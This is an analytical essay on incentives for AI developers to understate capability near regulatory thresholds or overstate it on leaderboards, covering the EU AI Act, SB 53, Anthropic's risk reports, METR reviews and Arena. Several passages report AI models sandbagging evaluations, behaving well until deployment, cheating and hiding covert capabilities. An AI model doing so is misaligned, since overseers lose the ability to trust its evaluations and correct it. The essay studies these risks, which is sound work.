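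The same thing happens with AI scores if a privilege begins at 40 and a restriction at 60. With a stake of 10 for each and the original costs, developers scoring from 37.5 to 40 would raise their scores to qualify for the privilege. Developers scoring from 60 to 70 would lower theirs to keep the privilege and avoid the restriction. Developers scoring between 40 and 60 would be honest.

If both consequences begin at the same score, only the difference between them matters. A benefit of 10 and a burden of 10 cancel, so the developer has no reason to distort the score. But the same benefit can be worth more to one company than to another. Suppose the burden is 10 for every company, while the benefit is 16 for a company that sells to the military and 4 for one that sells a chatbot to the public. Although the average benefit equals the burden, the military supplier would overstate its score from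 up to 1.5 points below the threshold, and the chatbot company would understate its score from up to 6 points above it.

A penalty for getting caught makes it easier to balance the benefit and the burden. With the earlier one-in-four chance of getting caught and a fine of 10, a developer stays honest as long as the two are within about 3.3 of each other. A government might be able to keep them that close for a group of similar companies. For the military supplier and the chatbot company, which each have a gap of 6, it would need a fine of at least 18 or a better chance of catching them.

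### Relaxing the assumptions

This model assumes that a developer has a single score. In practice, a developer's AI system takes many tests, and it might do badly on the biology questions that worry a regulator while doing well on the programming tasks that customers care about. Separate tests make understating less harmful to the business, because a low score on the dangerous skill loses the developer few sales. Where the dangerous skill and the useful skill are the same, as with finding flaws in software, a low score is more likely to hurt the business.

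Unravelling can also weaken when there are several qualities to report. A working paper co-written by the economist V. Joseph Hotz shows that when products differ in several ways and customers want different things, even a firm with a high-quality product may prefer to stay silent when disclosure is free. This is because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to cut their prices.

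Developers may not know their AI model's true capability either, and chance can move a score. Suppose luck can add or take away up to 3 points, with every value in between equally likely, and the developer has one attempt. Under the restriction, a developer whose model has a true capability of 49 now has a one-in-three chance of scoring 50 or more, so it gives up 2 to lower its score by 2 points and avoid an expected loss of 3.3. Developers with true capabilities from 47 to 57 now understate, instead of those from 50 to 60, and some of them were never over the threshold.

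Luck affects the privilege differently. Each point that a developer adds near the threshold raises its chance of passing by only one-sixth, which is worth about 1.7. No developer overstates when each point costs 4, so test designers could add some luck on purpose. But overstating is still worthwhile if training on public questions costs only 1 per point. Luck also helps a developer that can rerun the test and submit its best result.

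A developer can also avoid learning about problems by not testing for them. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) analyses a firm that can pay for a test of its product, such as a clinical trial, and must by law disclose any problems it finds. Stricter enforcement makes the firm less likely to hide bad results, but also less likely to run the test. It also makes silence more valuable, because the public trusts a silent firm more when inspectors have looked for hidden problems and found none. The largest possible fine is therefore not always the best one. If a law punished AI developers for hiding dangerous results but didn't require them to test for danger, everyone could end up knowing less.

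Requiring firms to do all their testing in the open isn't always better than letting them test privately and choose whether to disclose the results. Herresthal compares the two in a case where the decision maker has a higher safety standard than the tester. Private testing can help the tester only if the decision maker is already fairly inclined to keep the product. In that case, it benefits both sides if their standards are far apart, but only the tester if their standards are close.

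Developers that don't know their own quality will probably favour simple pass-or-fail tests if they can choose the test, according to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019). The paper suggests that a planner could improve the information in the market by raising the standard for passing.

The AI model itself may hide what it can do. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a game in which the AI is the player. An evaluator tests one copy and decides whether to deploy another. An AI with its own goals gains only if it is deployed and then acts on those goals, so it may behave well until deployment. The game leaves out the developer's stake.

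The model so far also assumes that the developer takes the test only once. Over several rounds, getting caught could lose it the trust of regulators and customers, which would work like a larger fine. Repeated testing can also discourage good results if officials respond to each one by raising the target. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies a related problem, in which a manager wants early warning from an employee who can tell whether a project is likely to succeed. It shows that the manager can get the warning at no extra cost only if she doesn't intervene in a way that affects the outcome. An AI evaluation that triggers restrictions is meant to lead to intervention, so getting honest warnings from it will probably involve an extra cost.

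Finally, the companies with the most to lose from a delay would supply the least reliable scores. If a delay would cost one company 40 and another only 1, and lowering a score costs each of them 1 per point, the first would understate a true score as high as 90, while the second would not understate one above 51.

Developers also differ in how good they are at gaming. Suppose a privilege requires a score of 50 and the stake is 10. One developer can raise its score at a cost of 1 per point, and another at a cost of 4. The first can pass with a true capability of 40, while the second needs 47.5. If the stake doubles to 20, the first can pass with 30 and the second needs 45. Passing then depends less on capability and more on skill at gaming. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, and adds that showing results to more people can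 make them less informative for those who already relied on them. For example, if a second government began awarding contracts based on a benchmark the first already used, the stake would rise and the scores could become less useful to the first.

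## Understating capability when a high score brings restrictions

Laws tend to base restriction thresholds on the computing power used to train an AI model, which the developer can work out before anyone runs a test. Developers' own safety policies mostly base them on what a dangerous model would be able to do.

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training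 used less computing power, for example because of its benchmark results.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. A developer that has trained any model above that threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework.

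A developer can't escape thresholds like these through weak elicitation, because they are based on training operations rather than correct answers. But they become less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). An ability that required 9 × 10²⁵ operations would require 3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁵ the year after that. A model with a dangerous ability can therefore fall below a fixed threshold even if its developer didn't try to evade it.

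### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before.

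According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the baseline for that doubling is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so one that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling.

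The consequences of crossing this threshold are fairly mild. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to those unilaterally. The company therefore has much less to gain from staying below the threshold than if crossing it meant a ban.

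The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, for example, needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. Google has one threshold for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

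In each of these schemes, the company sets the threshold, decides whether its model has reached it, and can revise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Revisions can make a rule stricter, clearer, or looser, but they make successive reports harder to compare.

### Ways to end up below a threshold

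A result can be low for many reasons, most of which don't require dishonesty. The table lists the more innocent ones first, although a developer could do anything in the table on purpose.

| What the developer does | Why the result is low | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with few tools or attempts | The model's best performance doesn't appear | The effect on scores is well documented; the reason for the weak testing is usually unknown |
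| Tests an early version | Later training may add abilities | Possible, and hard for outsiders to rule out |
| Chooses narrow tests | They miss some routes to harm | Documented in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, without evidence of intent |
| Reads unclear results favourably | Doubt counts in the developer's favour | Documented in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, without evidence of intent |
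| Designs a model to stay under a compute limit | The law counts operations, not ability | Possible, but efficient training has other attractions |
| Trains a model to fail chosen tests | The model hides what it can do | Possible in experiments; none of the company cases below involves it |

The experiments on deliberate underperformance show what a dishonest developer could do, but not whether any company has done it or how often.

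A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating. METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading rested partly on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist". Anthropic argues in the August report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists the possibility that these are stronger than it believes among the limitations of its analysis.

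### Anthropic's reports on automated research

Anthropic's reports about its own research are the best-documented recent example of how a developer handles results near a threshold, largely because Anthropic let METR see unpublished material. The example therefore can't show whether other companies do better or worse.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

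METR also criticised the scope of the argument, saying that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and had missed the possibility that AI might speed research up a great deal before then. A narrow choice of test can make a model look safer, because a model could fail every test of whether it can replace a researcher and still make each researcher much faster.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had therefore made a weak case for a conclusion that was probably true. If Anthropic was biased towards a reassuring answer, the bias probably did not lead it to a wrong one in this instance.

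By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. Models were scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show that an ability was missing. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Without useful tests, it had to rely more on trends and judgement, which leave more room for a favourable reading.

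In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

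METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "less than two" would probably picture something like 1.5. If an estimate of 1.97 could easily be wrong by a few tenths, "less than two" shows only which side of the threshold the central figure fell on.

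METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

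This is evidence of understatement in the public wording, and much weaker evidence that Anthropic gave the wrong answer about the threshold. It isn't evidence of a plan to mislead, since the company disclosed its doubts to METR and let METR publish a critical review. But the company left those doubts out of the public version, which made it look further from its threshold than it may have been.

### How the choice of measure moves the result

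METR carried out this review as part of a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. METR studied Anthropic's records but did not ask to test the company's unreleased models.

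Much of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Each estimate in the table is the recent rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period, so 2 means twice as fast.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---:|
| METR's overall judgement, using published and redacted evidence | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |
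| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A company could find a respectable analysis that put it below 2 if it wanted to stay there, or well above 2 if it wanted to impress investors. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

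Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of it came from AI, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. On a simple reading, 80% of a doubling means that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Whether a threshold is met could then depend on its wording. Anthropic's could be met, because it requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling, but a threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself would not be.

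The choice of what to measure matters even more. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra, who works at METR and wrote in a personal capacity, argues that a large figure for individual researchers is consistent with a doubling in overall progress.

Her argument starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration, so they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then

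pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

With the same compute, going 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. These estimates are rough and depend heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

If the formula is approximately right, doubling researchers' labour would make algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast. A threshold based on researchers' productivity would therefore take effect long before one based on overall progress. A company could have good reasons to choose the later threshold, since overall progress is arguably closer to what people are worried about. But an outsider comparing two companies' statements that they had not reached "a doubling" would need to know what each company was measuring.

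METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions would also protect a company that was understating its results. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

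### When companies say that they have reached a threshold

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier statement is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

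A company that wanted to understate its progress could have waited for firmer evidence. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed one only afterwards. Its policy counts expected progress, which makes the threshold easier to cross and reduces the risk of recognizing an acceleration too late.

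Still, this is an imperfect test of whether developers will admit results that bring restrictions. Anthropic made the statement in a prospectus for potential investors, some of whom would welcome faster progress, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. The consequences under Anthropic's own policy were also modest. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

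On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal evaluations found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding by AI agents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the same month, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

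These cases count against the prediction that companies will always find a way to stay below their own thresholds. They don't show how often companies succeed, because staying below a threshold doesn't make news the way reaching one does. A low result alone also doesn't show whether a company gamed the evaluation. Google may have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was below both research thresholds simply because the model was in fact below them.

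### Staying under a limit on training

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

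A figure below 10²⁶ operations could mean that a company designed its model to stay under California's threshold, or that it found cheaper ways to train, which would save money with or without the law. Such a model could also be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. And under California's law, a developer that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier developer, so keeping its other models smaller would not free it from every duty.

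The disclosure is stronger evidence about the threshold than about Anthropic. If models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can advance the frontier, a law that uses that figure to identify the most capable models will miss some of them. Regulators also depend on developers for training compute figures, since public estimates have tended to be wrong.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

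Loss has the advantage that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Examples in a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), suggest that this omission is serious:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
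|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index, and this would not have required anyone at OpenAI to hide anything. oaoage also reports Kaplan's concerns that developers can shift the measured loss through their choices of training setup and scoring format, and that a limit could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. These are predictions about what companies might do under a limit that does not yet exist.

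A limit on computing power would also have to deal with relabelling. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss restricting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that would work even if companies changed or redescribed their activities to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but safety research would then use up the same allowance. They prefer to exclude some activities and to err on the side of counting too much. A company would still have a reason to describe a borderline project as safety research, and it might sincerely believe the description.

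### Whether looking weak costs too much

One objection to this argument is that competition may keep scores accurate. AI companies publish benchmark scores to attract customers, investors and researchers, so a developer that understated its model's abilities to avoid a restriction would be helping its competitors.

This argument is persuasive for abilities that customers pay for. A developer is unlikely to publish a poor programming score to avoid extra safeguards, especially when customers can try the model themselves. OpenAI could hardly have advertised Astra as a major advance in coding and cybersecurity while telling regulators that it was mediocre at both.

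But although pride gives a company a reason to report high scores, it gives no particular reason to be strict about whether those scores cross a threshold. Anthropic's public statement in August described AI as speeding up research significantly, which customers and investors could find impressive, while placing the company just under the figure that mattered for its policy.

Commercial pride also does little to stop companies from understating abilities that ordinary customers don't want, such as helping to make biological weapons. Nor does it stop them from understating training compute, since reaching the frontier with less compute makes a company look clever.

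Unreleased models are another gap in the argument. As Brinsa notes, a company can use a model internally to help build its successor while the public has only the previous generation. Customers cannot discover that such a model is more capable than its developer has reported. Thresholds for automated research apply to exactly this kind of use, so commercial pride does the least to support them, and they depend the most on what the developer chooses to show an evaluator.

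## Overstating capability when a high score brings rewards

Official schemes don't yet reward good results on capability evaluations, so the best evidence of what developers do when high scores bring rewards comes from public leaderboards, which rank AI models by their test results.

High scores bring large rewards. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies promote new models with coding scores, and customers use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. Willison (April 2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on one leaderboard's scores.

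An official privilege usually has a threshold, and a single body decides who has reached it. That body can ask for access to the model, repeat the test and take the privilege away. Market rewards come from many customers and investors, most of whom see only the published score. These rewards also rise gradually with the score. A developer far above a privilege threshold has no reason to overstate its score, but almost every developer on a leaderboard would like to move up, and one that reports honestly may lose its place to one that doesn't.

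However, customers can try a model and switch to another if it disappoints them, and a misleading leaderboard entry seldom carries the legal risk of a false statement to a government buyer. Leaderboards can therefore show which methods raise a score, but not how often developers would use them to win an official privilege.

### Training on the test's own questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a fault and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had another model try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details they remembered. All three could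 reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task in at least some cases. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

A model can score higher by remembering fixes to the software projects it is tested on. This can happen without cheating, because the projects are public and many developers train models on them. Remembering a fix doesn't make a model better at fixing software, so its real ability hardly rises.

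Memory also helps models solve tasks that skill alone can't. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. A model that failed all the flawed tasks could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered when the project had added a feature the task didn't mention.

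Outsiders can study contamination more directly when a developer publishes its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German consortium's model trained partly on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), people who examined the data found that it also contained rephrased questions from the test set of GPQA, a science benchmark. The consortium blamed a quirk in how GPQA is published and corrected its report two weeks after the first version.

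The leading commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the developer that got caught was one of the more open ones. Prompting a closed model for answers can show that it was trained on some of the questions, but not how much this raised its score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish checks for leaked questions and a second score on a cleaner subset of the test, where one exists.

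### Training for the kind of question

The Soofi S practice questions were meant to teach the model the format of the tests. Whether such training improves real ability depends on how closely the test resembles what people use the model for.

The best evidence comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then estimates a quality R for each model, using a formula from statistics called the Bradley–Terry model:

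P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

In other words, Arena looks for the set of qualities that best explains who beat whom, and ranks the models by it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small language model for the same length of time, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. Another AI model judged each copy's answers against a rival model's. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

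| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while academic knowledge slipped slightly. The model probably got better at answering the kinds of requests Arena users make, in a style the judge liked. A customer with similar requests would benefit, but one who took the score as a measure of general ability would be wrong about what had improved.

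LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment can't show the same gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings match Arena's very closely, but rankings that match for ordinary models may diverge once a developer trains for the test.

Developers can get suitable training data by taking part in Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. Some of the requests also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

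### Submitting many variants and publishing the best

A developer can also raise its score without any training, by privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the developer gains about 3 points by chance.

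Three extra points can decide whether a model just below a threshold reaches it, but they make little difference to a model far from the threshold. The table shows the chance of reaching a threshold of 50.

| True score | One variant | Best of ten variants |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 46 | 2% | 21% |
| 48 | 16% | 82% |
| 50 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 55 | 99% | Almost certain |

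Suppose a privilege threshold lets through only one in six models with a true score of 48. If developers could each try ten variants of such a model, four in five would get at least one through. This assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently. On a benchmark with fixed questions, the choice of questions would affect all ten variants similarly, so the gain would be smaller.

Choosing the top-scoring variant doesn't improve real ability if the variants are equally capable, but it can if they differ. Suppose their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measured score would then be about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead would come from real ability. This supports LMArena's argument that private testing helps developers find their best models, but the published score would still be about 2 points too high.

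Singh and colleagues analysed records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers to find out how common the practice was. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other developers' models ranked in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model finished 38 points and nine places apart.

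LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary chance, because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since identical copies would end up at least that far apart about a quarter of the time if the margins are the usual 95% ones. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the best of several scores is exploiting chance.

The size of the advantage from testing several variants is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena says such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed, and puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The researchers' own entries suggest a figure much closer to LMArena's. With margins of error as wide as theirs, the best of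 ten equally good variants would gain about 17 points, and a gain of 100 would require real differences in quality between variants.

Even 11 points can matter when the leading models are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model on Arena won only 58% of its contests against the twentieth-ranked model. On Arena's chess-style rating scale, that is a difference of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place if the models are evenly spaced. A model that gained 11 points by luck would then rise almost four places.

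LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested more of them that year than OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

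Hays and colleagues proved that, under Arena's existing method, a developer with a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first can improve its odds by openly entering copies of the same model, since one copy may score higher by luck. They suggest asking each developer to rank its own models beforehand. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all get the lowest of their scores. For example, if a developer ranks copy A above copy B, but A scores 1,052 and B scores 1,069, both get 1,052, so the developer doesn't benefit from B's higher score.

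### The Llama 4 entry on Arena

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. A version of Maverick, one of these models, took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many people assumed it was the one the public would get. When they used the released model, they noticed that it lacked the lively, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

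LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could compare the answers. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd according to remio, a company blog and a weaker source than the others. The second-place entry was a different model, though some accounts describe the result as a fall from second place. Voters did prefer the customised model, but its rank was misleading because it helped to advertise the public version, which hadn't achieved that rank.

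According to remio, Meta at first blamed differences between computing environments for the gap between its published results and other people's tests. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different explanation in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was in a position to know, but he hadn't led the team and was leaving on bad terms. It is also unclear how much Meta gained from its 27 private variants, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' scores.

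Arena has since closed the gap in its rules that Meta's entry exposed. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, a developer that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

The rules on private variants have changed less. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena still lets developers test several variants, withdraw them and see the results privately. But if a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena's 2025 proposal applied this only to developers that tested more than ten models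 at once, and required 2,000 new votes.

New votes aren't affected by the luck in the old ones, so they shrink the advantage, but only slowly if Arena keeps counting both. An 11-point advantage after 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points after another 2,000.

### Choosing favourable tools and numbers of attempts

A developer can raise a model's score without changing the model by changing the test conditions. Starace's experiment with scaffolds showed that the software around a model can change its score by tens of points. Allowing more attempts also helps when one success is enough. A model that solves a task half the time has about a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts.

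The model's underlying ability doesn't rise, and the higher score is a fair guide only for customers who have the same tools and can tell which answer is right.

In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for coding by AI agents, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that the scores gave a complete comparison, because the companies had disclosed so little about their tools, prompts and methods. The missing details make the comparison unreliable, but they don't prove that Meta chose its conditions to favor its model.

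Test conditions also change when nobody is trying to sell anything. Epoch AI, an independent research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs 484 of the 500 tasks. It made major upgrades to its own scaffold in February 2026, so a score from that March may be higher than one from January even if the models are equally good.

### Influencing which benchmarks count

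A developer can also improve its standing by drawing attention to tests that suit its models. This doesn't change what any model can do, though it may affect what developers work on next.

OpenAI's treatment of coding benchmarks shows how much influence one developer can have. When it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it urged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and retracted the recommendation. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, while others left out requirements that a model would have had to guess or remember.

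OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified shows that a developer can influence which scores people look at, but it gives no good reason to think that OpenAI abused that influence. The company published evidence of contamination in its own model. It also later gave up another benchmark on which scores were rising fast, which weighs against the suspicion that it dropped SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed.

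Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, predict that developers will try harder to influence benchmarks as more depends on the scores. In their model, question j starts with a weight ω⁰ⱼ in the benchmark. A company that puts effort ℓ into influencing the design changes this to

ωⱼ = ω⁰ⱼ + λℓaⱼ,

where aⱼ indicates whether the question favours the company, and λ is how open the designers are to influence. The company's profit is the reward for its score, minus what it spends on improving the model, tuning it to the test and gaining influence. Esposito and Zhang conclude that influence pays better when the stakes are higher or λ is larger. Since a question with no weight is in effect left out, the model also covers the choice of what to test.

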